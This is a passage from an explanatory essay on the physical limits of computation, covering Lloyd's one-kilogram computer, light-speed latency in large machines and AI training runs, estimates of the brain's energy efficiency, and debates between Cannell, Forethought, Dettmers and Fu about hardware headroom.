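changes a second. For one joule, this is about 6 × 10^33. Sandberg gives the formula as 2E/h, which is half as much. Lloyd explains the difference: a system that passes through a long series of distinct states can go only half as fast as one that flips between two.

Using many processors doesn't raise the limit that energy sets on a machine's total speed. If a machine divides its energy equally among a thousand parts, each part can run only a thousandth as fast, so the total stays the same. According to Lloyd, small experimental quantum computers already flip their bits at the maximum rate for the energy involved. They are slow because that energy is tiny, and nearly all the rest of their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms.

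### How much a region can store

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits the information in a region of space. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. Sandberg explains the reasoning. The size of the region limits where its particles can be, and the energy limits how fast they can move. Quantum uncertainty then prevents anyone from dividing these possibilities into finer and finer distinctions, so the number of distinguishable states is finite.

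For a mass at rest, the bound is 2.58 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre of radius. A hydrogen atom could hold at most about four million bits, and a proton 44. One kilogram in a one-litre sphere, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

The bound allows more information than any ordinary system can hold, but a black hole reaches it exactly. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres and hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, the number the formula gives for that radius. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have, to know whether anyone could compute with such an object. It would also evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

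### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd asked what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do if only the laws of physics limited it. The mass contains mc² = 8.99 × 10^16 joules. Assuming that all of this energy goes into computing, the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives the maximum speed as

2 × 8.99 × 10^16 / (3.142 × 1.0545 × 10^-34) = 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

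Lloyd's estimate of the memory limit is tighter than the Bekenstein bound. A system with N possible states can store log2 N bits, so he counts the possible states of a litre of space containing 8.99 × 10^16 joules. The number is greatest when the energy takes the form of heat. Lloyd models the heat as pure light, the simplest case, and finds that a litre of light contains this much energy at 5.87 × 10^8 kelvins. The entropy of light is 4E/3T, which comes to 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, or 2.13 × 10^31 bits after dividing by k ln 2. Including other kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly. The Bekenstein bound for the same litre is almost a hundred billion times higher.

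With that many bits, each could change about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second. A bit could change roughly ten billion times while light crossed the machine, so distant parts would have to work mostly on their own.

Nobody could build this computer. All its matter would have to turn into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. A litre would have to hold energy equal to about 21 megatons of TNT. Light at that density presses outwards with about 3 × 10^19 pascals. Sandberg estimates that the bonds in diamond fail at 1.6 × 10^11 pascals, so the container would need to be nearly 200 million times as strong as diamond.

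Someone would also have to steer the machine through an exact sequence of states. It would make errors, and it could correct them only by radiating heat from its surface. Even at nearly 600 million kelvins, Lloyd finds, it could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. At that error rate it would radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter with its atoms intact. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, each of which might store one bit. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons could change each bit about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations a second. Sandberg points out that at faster rates than this, the energy involved exceeds that of the chemical bonds, and the molecules start to break apart.

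This machine is also far from practical, though it wouldn't have to withstand a nuclear explosion. If each operation erased one bit at 300 kelvins, it would release nearly 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, about 165 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so it would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Reading out even 10^23 bits of its memory at 10^12 bits a second would take more than 3,000 years.

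Lloyd later estimated how much the whole observable universe could have computed since the Big Bang. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, gives the result as no more than about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. As a rough check, the ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of roughly 10^53 kilograms, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. At 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second for each kilogram, that makes about 2 × 10^121 operations, which is close to Lloyd's figure given how uncertain the inputs are. The estimate counts every physical change as an operation, useful or not, so no computer built so far in the observable universe can have done more.

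### Physical law, materials and cooling

Lloyd's figures for a one-kilogram computer vary by many orders of magnitude, depending on what one assumes about the machine. The last row of the table adds a machine that erases a bit with every operation and has a cooling system that can remove one kilowatt of heat.

| One-kilogram machine | Most operations a second | What sets the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
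| All mass turned into energy | 5 × 10^50 | Margolus–Levitin theorem |
| Atoms intact, one bit per nucleus | 10^40 | Energies of electrons and chemical bonds |
| One bit erased per operation, 300 kelvins, one kilowatt of cooling | 3 × 10^23 | Landauer's limit and the cooling system |

Only the limit in the first row follows from physical law and the mass alone. The second would change if engineers could compute with something denser than ordinary matter. The third is the most relevant to machines like today's, and engineers can raise it without new physics by improving the cooling or erasing less information.

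Memory also depends on materials. Sandberg cites an estimate that carbon-based molecules could store a bit in about ten atoms, which gives 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. A litre would hold 5 × 10^24 bits, several million times less than Lloyd's explosive litre. The compressed matter of a white dwarf star might store 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre, but it is much less clear whether it could also process them.

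Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so at 30 kelvins it is a tenth of what it is at 300. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat from 30 kelvins up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator uses nine joules of work for every joule of heat it removes, which brings the total back to the room-temperature figure.

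In deep space a machine could stay cold without a refrigerator, but cold surfaces radiate very little heat. A square metre at 300 kelvins can radiate the heat of at most 1.6 × 10^23 erasures a second. At 30 kelvins the limit is a thousandth of that, so a cold machine needs less energy per erasure but a far larger surface to perform them at the same rate.

These formulas apply to brains and chips alike. A human brain works at about 310 kelvins, where Landauer's limit is 3% higher than at 300. But a machine's designers can choose its temperature, materials and power supply, change how much information it erases, and make it larger. A person thinking without tools is limited to body temperature, brain tissue and the power the body can supply.

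## The speed of light and the size of a machine

Doubling a machine's width, height and depth makes room for about eight times as many parts, but a signal then takes twice as long to cross it. The delay before a signal from one part reaches another, which engineers call latency, can't be shorter than the time light would take to cover the distance. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum.

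The table compares machines of several sizes with a brain. The last column gives the time for a job of a billion sequential steps, each needing a result from the far side of the machine or brain.

| Distance | Signal | One crossing | A billion crossings in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip, 3 cm | Light | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Computer hall, 300 m | Light | 1 microsecond | 17 minutes |
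| Half the Earth's circumference | Light | 67 milliseconds | 2.1 years |
| Jupiter's diameter | Light | 0.47 seconds | 15 years |
| Brain, 15 cm | Fast nerve fibre, 100 m/s | 1.5 milliseconds | 17 days |
| Brain, 15 cm | Slow nerve fibre, 1 m/s | 150 milliseconds | 4.8 years |

Internal delays in a brain range from 1.5 to 150 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in 1.5 milliseconds and 45,000 kilometres in 150 milliseconds. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so a machine that size could have internal delays within the brain's range. A machine the size of Jupiter would have delays of up to about three times the longest in a brain.

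Light in optical fibre travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, taking 5 microseconds per kilometre, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A signal takes 100 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth at that speed. The switches at each data centre add about 28 microseconds, as much delay as 5.6 kilometres of fibre, so inside a single hall the equipment can cause more delay than the distance.

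Delay slows a computation much less when the work can be split. Suppose two computers on opposite sides of the Earth each test half of the possible factors of a number and compare results once an hour. The 67-millisecond delay adds about one part in 50,000 to the time. Many jobs also include steps that have to run in order, and by Amdahl's law those steps limit how much splitting the work can speed up the whole job.

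Nobody knows for certain how many problems require long chains of steps that can't be shortened. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) separates problems that many processors can finish quickly from problems that need a long chain, but the distinction rests on a widely held but unproved assumption. Even if the assumption is right, typical instances of the second kind might still divide well among many processors. According to the paper, exponential growth in the total work may also matter more than the length of the chain for especially hard problems.

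### Size, density and pace

Sandberg measures how large a machine is relative to its own pace with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

which counts the steps a part could take while a signal crosses the machine. A brain 0.1 metres long, with signals at 100 metres a second and steps of a millisecond, scores 1. Sandberg put the microprocessors of 1999 at between 0.001 and 0.01. A 3 cm chip running at three billion steps a second would score 0.3 even if its signals moved at the full speed of light, so chips have lost most of that margin.

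Speeding up a computer's parts raises the ratio between the time a signal takes to cross the machine and the time a part takes to perform one operation. A very dense, fast computer therefore has to be highly parallel. For the one-kilogram computer that Lloyd imagined, the ratio is about ten billion.

Shrinking the machine shortens the time light takes to cross it, but it also shortens the time each bit takes to change, so the ratio of the two falls slowly. In Lloyd's formula, memory at a fixed energy is proportional to the radius raised to the power 3/4. If the radius shrinks 10,000-fold, light crosses the machine in a ten-thousandth of the time, but the memory shrinks a thousandfold. Each remaining bit then has a thousand times the energy and changes a thousand times as fast, so the ratio falls only tenfold. Lloyd finds that computation becomes entirely serial only when the machine is a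 black hole.

Sandberg uses the ratio to estimate the maximum size of a mind. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. A similar mind running as software at the human pace could therefore extend about 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second, before delays began to slow it. The maximum width shrinks in proportion to the speedup, to 3 kilometres at 10,000 times the human pace and 30 metres at a million times. A ball 30 metres wide still has about ten million times the volume of a human brain.

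Heat may limit the size of such a machine sooner than light does. The heat a solid ball produces grows with the cube of its radius, but its cooling surface grows only with the square. By Sandberg's formula, a ball that can withstand 1,000 kelvins and releases P watts per cubic metre can have a radius of at most 170/P kilometres. At the full 30,000 kilometres across, it could release only about a hundredth of a watt per cubic metre. Radiators outside the ball would relax this limit but add distance.

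Gravity also limits the size of a machine. A solid diamond ball would crush its own centre at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Halving the density doubles the possible radius and quadruples the possible mass, so a builder can use more computing material, but signals take longer to cross the machine. By this rule, a diamond-like machine as wide as Jupiter would have to be about half as dense as water.

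Wiring also takes up a larger share of a machine's space as the machine grows. If the number of processors grows with the volume, as r^3, and the length of long cables grows with r, the space the cables need grows as r^4. Sandberg sketches a planet-sized machine called Zeus in which each processor has 100 links, only about one of which goes to a distant part of the machine. Even so, the long links fill 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick around a ball of cable.

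Sandberg compares Zeus with two even more speculative designs. Uranos is a swarm of devices that surrounds the Sun at the Earth's distance and runs on sunlight. Chronos is a 100-kilometre ball of matter at least as dense as an atomic nucleus.

| Design | Typical delay between distant parts | Steps a part could take in that time | Bits erased per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeus | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^32 |
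| Uranos | 11 minutes | 7 × 10^14 | 7.9 × 10^45 |
| Chronos | 0.3 milliseconds | 3 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^53 |

Chronos is by far the smallest, but its parts are the most isolated from one another because they switch so fast. Uranos is extremely slow to coordinate, but it can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits a second as Zeus because it has far more energy and cooling surface. Sandberg suggests combining the two, so that machines like Zeus orbit as memory while the swarm does the processing.

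### Latency and the training of AI models

Training a large AI model, for example, involves some work that computers can do in parallel and some that they must do in order. A model consists of layers of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, the computers run a batch of text through the layers in order, measure the errors in the model's predictions, and work backwards through the layers to correct the parameters. Many GPUs can share the batch within a step, but the next step can't start until the corrections are made.

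Developers have relied mainly on this sharing to train larger models. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the first transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Training took 12 hours on 8 GPUs for the first transformer and two months on about 16,000 GPUs for Llama 3.1.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated where this would stop working for a three-month run. In their model, each step contains 400 matrix multiplications that have to happen in order, and each takes at least 9 microseconds however many GPUs there are. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch, the model can learn from at most 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.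 A rule of thumb gives 20 tokens for each parameter, so the largest model has 4.3 × 10^14 parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which makes

6 × 4.3 × 10^14 × 8.6 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^31 operations.

Beyond this "latency wall", extra GPUs would not help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to start falling much earlier, at about 2 × 10^28 operations, because chips would spend too much time moving data. At the growth rate of the time, that point was about three years away.

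The speed of light contributes little to the 9 microseconds, because light travels 2.7 kilometres in that time. About half is the minimum time a GPU takes for even a small matrix multiplication, and most of the rest comes from network equipment. The paper treats a tenfold cut, to 0.9 microseconds, as perhaps the most that present kinds of technology could achieve. That would raise the wall a hundredfold, because ten times as many steps allow ten times as much text and, by the rule of thumb, a model ten times as large. Light travels 270 metres in 0.9 microseconds, so the size of the hall would then begin to matter.

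Larger batches raise the limit in the same way, but beyond a critical batch size, increasing the size further adds little to what the model learns in each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called for more research on this, and later work has been fairly encouraging. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size is near zero at the start of training, rises quickly and then levels off. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them.

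Other researchers have measured how the critical size grows with the amount of training text. Epoch AI uses a finding that it grows roughly as the square root of that amount, and extrapolates to 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. A formula in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which raises the amount of text to the power 0.47, gives about 360 million for the same run. Both figures are far above the 4 million in the 2024 calculation and, with nothing else changed, would move the latency wall out by four to five orders of magnitude. However, both are extrapolated well beyond the measured runs.

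Companies have also begun to spread training over several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 GPUs in separate buildings since Llama 4. Ninety-nine per cent of messages arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. Meta divided each batch of text and the model's parameters among the buildings. Parameters and corrections had to travel between buildings, but much of that exchange could overlap with calculation.

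How engineers divide the work can matter more than the distance. In one of the simulations by Li and colleagues, groups of 1,024 GPUs passed corrections round a ring. Raising the delay between buildings to a millisecond slowed training sharply because each hop carried only a small piece of data. Dividing the model by layers made the same delay much less harmful. Choosing a better arrangement for each job sped up training by up to 65% compared with Meta's production settings.

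Meta's experience doesn't refute the 2024 forecast. Training the largest Llama 4 model took about 5 × 10^25 operations, based on Epoch AI's figures for its size and training text. That is roughly 1/400 of the amount at which efficiency was predicted to fall.

Epoch AI has worked out a plan for a run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which is above that point. It would link 23 sites through 4,800 kilometres of fibre and take about 100 days. Each step would last nearly five seconds, and signals would need 24 milliseconds to travel the network. Sending the corrections would take about 220 milliseconds in all, mostly because of the amount of data. With the smaller batch of 360 million tokens, each step would have to finish in about 1.5 seconds, and the exchange would add up to 14% to the training time instead of 5%. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The plan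 assumes that engineers have already solved the coordination problems inside each site.

Some practical evidence supports training at such distances. Epoch AI reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA tested the approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. But NVIDIA warns that delays between regions are often 20 milliseconds or more and can slow the exchange of corrections.

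Time still limits some training methods. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studies training that repeats a limited stock of text many times, which can work better with small batches. One extrapolated run would need 6,144 GPUs, which a large company could supply, but would last 22.6 years. Each step would take about two seconds, long enough for light to cross a 300-metre hall two million times. Faster chips or a method that needs fewer steps would therefore shorten the run far more than a smaller building would.

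### Does delay cap intelligence?

Light-speed delay limits how large a tightly connected mind can be at a given pace of thought. It would limit intelligence in general only if every part of a mind had to receive signals from every other part before the whole could act, and human brains don't work that way. Sandberg points out that fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems intervene when needed. People can feel that they consciously started an action that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectures that minds with more such levels could be much larger and still act as one.

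If the parts are too far apart even for that, they can work as separate minds. Two minds running at 10,000 times the human pace on opposite sides of the Earth would experience the 67-millisecond delay as about 11 minutes, similar to the wait when colleagues exchange emails. At a million times the human pace, the delay would feel like 19 hours. Scientists once collaborated by letters that took weeks to arrive, and each could do months of work between letters.

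## How far brains and present machines are from the ceilings

A physical ceiling keeps machines from doing much better than people only if people are already close to it. If the brain works far below the ceiling, machines can surpass the brain and still have a lot of room to improve. A system's headroom is the gap between its current performance and the relevant ceiling.

An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. Researchers can't count its operations directly, as they can a chip's, so they estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same tasks equally well.

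*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares four ways of answering that question. The most direct is to count the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

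Another way to estimate how much computation it would take to match the brain is to take a part of the nervous system whose job engineers can imitate, such as the retina, and scale its computation up to the whole brain. Carlsmith also considered how much information neurons pass to one another, and the most computation the brain's energy supply could support. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

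The energy method rests on Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing a bit must release. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules,

so 20 watts can pay for at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

The number of additions a brain could do differs from that figure, because one arithmetic operation may erase many bits or, if it is reversible, none. A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum loses about 8 bits. Takahashi estimates that the loss for N-bit numbers ranges from N bits in an ideal design to N log N in a realistic one, which is 10 to 33 bits when N is 10.

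At ten erasures per operation, 20 watts would allow 6.7 × 10^20 operations a second, which is 670,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain. Takahashi puts the brain at 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 34,000. Across Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17, the gap is four to eight orders of magnitude. Most of that spread comes from not knowing what to count as an operation in a brain.

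### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky put the gap between the brain's energy efficiency and the physical limit at about six orders of magnitude. Jacob Cannell thinks this is badly wrong, and argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a device of its size. On Yudkowsky's estimate, hardware could still improve about a millionfold after machines matched the brain, while on Cannell's, matching the brain would already use up most of the possible improvement.

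Cannell's argument starts with thermal noise. Heat jostles the parts of a computer, so a bit needs an energy barrier to hold its value. Landauer's limit at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). By Cannell's figures, a bit with a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts is wrong 49% of the time, and one with a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts is wrong 1% of the time. Reliable computing takes about 1 electronvolt, or about fifty times the limit.

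The main published reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that the energy holding a bit in place doesn't have to become heat, because a machine could recover all of it except Landauer's minimum. Cannell answers that conventional computers lose the whole amount, and that recovering it requires reversible computing, which may never be practical at room temperature. Physics does allow the recovery, but the computers people can buy don't do it. Vaire's test chip does recover energy, but it saved only about 30%.

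Cannell then treats each synapse as a tiny multiplier that represents a number by how many charged particles cross it. A count of N particles fluctuates by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes about 256^2, or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication takes about 6,500 electronvolts. Cannell calculates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses together.

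But a computer doesn't have to represent numbers by crowds of particles. The reply calculates that a digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than that method would take. Cannell objects that this figure leaves out the energy any real multiplier needs for reliability and internal wiring.

Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, and here Cannell estimates a minimum of 10^-19 joules to send a bit one nanometre. His figures imply about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, or 10^18 nanometres. At 10 bits a second, sending signals through all of it takes

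10 × 10^18 × 10^-19 = 1 watt,

and he finds that estimates of what the brain really spends on signals are within a factor of ten or so.

The reply again denies that physics requires this much energy, since moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires could carry signals with very little energy, although Cannell considers light waves far too long for wiring inside a chip and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* found a more ordinary counterexample in a 10-gigabit network cable, which sends data 100 metres using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre, at least 20 times below Cannell's figure for reliable wires. A thick cable is a poor guide to wiring on the scale of a neuron, but it shows that Cannell's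 figure is not a minimum set by physics.

As a check on his result, Cannell estimates that the GPUs of 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of the limit for conventional chips. He also estimates that the brain does a similar amount of computation on a thirtieth of the power, so it must be at least as close to the limit. One commenter objected that this assumes thinking needs all the computation Cannell attributes to the brain. Brains and artificial neural networks might both waste most of their computation.

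His evidence that they don't comes mainly from vision. People recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain's circuits for seeing can't be much shorter than they are. They could still be much larger than necessary. Another commenter suggested that the best algorithm for some task might need few operations overall but a thousand steps in sequence. Neurons are too slow to run such an algorithm, so evolution would not have found it, but a chip could run it.

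After critics pressed him, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, his view allows for a gap of several orders of magnitude between the brain and Landauer's limit, because the brain may be close to the best that anyone could build with dissipative wires and noisy analogue parts but still far from the best that physics allows.

### If the brain is efficient

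Even if Cannell were entirely right, machines would still have many ways to outdo people. His conclusion applies to a learner with 10 watts, a radius of 10 centimetres and about ten billion moments of experience to learn from, and a machine's builders can change all three.

Commenters compared the brain to a bird, which flies many miles on little food. Aeroplanes burn far more energy but fly faster, and fuel is cheap enough to make that practical. Cannell estimates that a thousand GPUs could run a thousand copies of one brain-sized mind on about a megawatt, if anyone knew how to write the software. Each copy would use a kilowatt, 100 times the brain's 10 watts, and at ten cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost under $900 a year. Cannell says the inefficiency wouldn't matter much, because human workers cost four or five orders of magnitude more than the energy.

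People have no equivalent of copying. Anything one of the thousand copies learns can go to all the others, and builders can make more copies as fast as they can obtain chips. A comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that the world's entire power production, less than 5 terawatts, would run 250 million human-level AIs even at 20 kilowatts each. According to the comment, the supply of GPUs is a nearer limit than energy.

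Cannell denies that such minds could think much faster than people. One GPU has far too little memory for a brain-sized network, which needs about a thousand of them. A million GPUs would give a million copies of the network, but none would think a thousand times faster. Building the network as one compact device would avoid this problem, but at a million times the brain's speed the device would draw 10 megawatts and become hotter than the Sun's surface.

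That power is less than a quarter of what the supercomputer LineShine uses, so the difficulty is removing the heat. One commenter calculated that water could carry away 400 megawatts if it were pumped at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres and warmed from freezing to boiling. Nobody has built anything like this for a brain-sized object. The memory problem, which comes up again below in Tim Dettmers's argument, is more serious for present machines.

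Cannell also grants that there is a strong case that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers, which evolution never selected for, and he excludes from his claim the methods people learn for work such as discovering physical theories. These tasks are closer to what most people mean by hard problems than seeing is.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell rejects the scenario in which a near-future AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours. But he has said he doesn't believe machines are incapable of reaching extreme superhuman levels. So even if every number in his work is right, it gives little support to the argument that hardness makes people and machines equally capable.

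### Energy per operation in current chips

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the efficiency of AI chips in early 2025 at about 10^13 operations per joule. Nvidia's GB300, which followed later that year, does up to 1.5 × 10^16 operations a second on four-bit numbers and draws about 1,400 watts, so its efficiency is about the same. LineShine's figure is much worse, but it covers a whole machine, including memory and network, working with 64-bit numbers.

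The table compares these with the least heat that Landauer's limit allows. It uses Takahashi's realistic estimate of N log N bits for LineShine, and Davidson and colleagues' assumption of about ten bits for 8-bit operations.

| Device | Joules per operation | Bits erased per operation | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine, 2026 | 1.9 × 10^-11 | 384 | 17 million |
| AI chip, early 2025 | 10^-13 | 10 | 3.5 million |
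| Brain, if it does 10^15 operations a second | 2 × 10^-14 | 10 | 670,000 |
| One switch of one transistor | 10^-17 | 1 | 3,500 |

On these figures, the brain is about five times as efficient as an AI chip, and both are far from the limit. The last row uses a 2017 estimate that Takahashi quotes. A single switch is much closer to the limit than a whole operation because an operation takes thousands of switches and also requires moving numbers around the chip.

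Designers got part of this efficiency by using shorter numbers. On Nvidia's GB200, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, and going from 8 to 4 doubles it again. Designers can halve the length only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

### Forethought's estimates of headroom

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, also estimated how far AI could progress before reaching physical limits. They measure progress in effective compute, in which halving the operations that software needs for the same result counts the same as doubling the hardware. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

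| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | How they reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip technology, present designs | 2 | Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold gain |
| Chip technology, near Landauer's limit | 6 in total | 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, against 10^13 in early 2025 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 100 times the share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| Chip production with solar power in space | 9 more | A billion times the energy again |
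| Software | 13 | Midpoint of a range from 9 to 17 |

The estimate of how much more efficient chips can become depends on which limit applies. Cannell used an engineering model of the smallest workable transistors and expected conventional GPUs to become only about three times as efficient as in 2021. By that standard, even a hundredfold gain is optimistic. Getting from a hundredfold to a millionfold gain would take a kind of chip that nobody has designed, and reversible computing could go beyond a millionfold.

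For production, the estimate starts with AI chips using 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, since data centres use 1 to 1.5% and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the whole energy supply by about 3,000. Capturing all of the Sun's light would add a further factor of about a billion, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. These figures measure how much energy exists and don't allow for the cost of building the collectors or for people wanting to use the land for something else.

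The software estimate is the largest and the least secure. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations, or 10^15 a second for about 30 years. They extended the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 operations. If an operation in the model is equivalent to one in the brain, people learn five orders of magnitude more efficiently than the model, and software could improve by at least that much.

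The other 4 to 12 orders of magnitude come from doing better than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they take in teaches them little, and evolution is a blind search that had to work with biological materials. Cannell would dispute this half of the estimate more than the first, because he expects only limited room for better algorithms. But he also estimates that language models like GPT-3 would need 3 to 4 orders of magnitude more words than a person to reach human performance. If that is right, today's software could improve a great deal just by catching up with the brain.

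Adding the rows gives 19 orders of magnitude of room for improvement from software and chips, 24 with production on Earth and 33 with all the Sun's energy. Hardware alone accounts for 20 of the 33. Those 20 would let a machine handle instances ten billion times larger on a problem that takes n^2 operations for an instance of size n, but would add only 66 to n on one that takes 2^n. So physics leaves machines an enormous amount of room to improve, but this barely helps with exhaustive search, and how much it helps elsewhere depends on the problem.

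### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that estimates of this kind ignore how computers work. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, December 2025), he argues against the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. His premise is that "computation is physical", and he complains that most people who write about superintelligence treat hardware as an abstract idea, as in a philosophical thought experiment (quoted in Appel, 2025, *Quoting Tim Dettmers*).

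Dettmers's main physical argument, as The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarises it, is that moving data takes time and energy. Ordinary computers keep memory and processor apart, so every number has to travel between them before the machine can use it, which engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. Dettmers also says that returns are diminishing and that GPUs won't improve meaningfully any more.

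By Cannell's figures, a network the size of a brain holds about 10^15 bits, and reading them all once from memory 3 centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules. Doing so a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores its connection strengths in the synapses that use them and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which is about 10,000 times less data. Moving data is also a problem for language models, on a smaller scale. According to an interview excerpt in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI*, loading one of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters is far more demanding than the multiplication that uses it. Companies therefore answer many users' queries together, so that each parameter they load is used for all of them.

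Memory has also grown slowly. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) found that the largest language models had been growing 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled. That pace couldn't last, and growth has since slowed among models whose sizes are published. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and DeepSeek V4, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion, about nine times as many.

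Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, answered a week later in his own essay. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but says that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity. When models answer queries, the figure is often below 10%. Fu also points out that the models of late 2025 were built on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what the newest chips could produce.

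Perfect use of the chips would thus make training up to five times cheaper and answering queries more than ten times cheaper. That gain of about one order of magnitude is worth having, but developers can get it only once. Fu's figures refute the claim that progress has already run out of room, but they don't rule out that happening in a few years.

Results from 2026 support parts of both cases. When DeepSeek V4 came out, AMD's MI355X chip could produce only one or two tokens a second for each user, far slower than people read. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that AMD's programmers raised the throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days on the same chip, largely by replacing generic code with routines written for the chip. The size of the gain reflects how bad the first version was as much as how much capacity was unused, but Fu's point is that first versions are bad. AI agents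 did similar work for the factoring records of the same year.

New hardware also helped, in a way that fits Dettmers's diagnosis that memory is the bottleneck better than it fits his forecast. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two generations of Nvidia systems running DeepSeek V4. The newer system has 1.5 times the memory of the older one and 1.5 times the speed on four-bit numbers, but moves data no faster. At its best, it produced 2.83 times as many tokens per GPU. The model's parameters fill about 800 gigabytes, and the extra memory removed a constraint on the software that had held the older system back.

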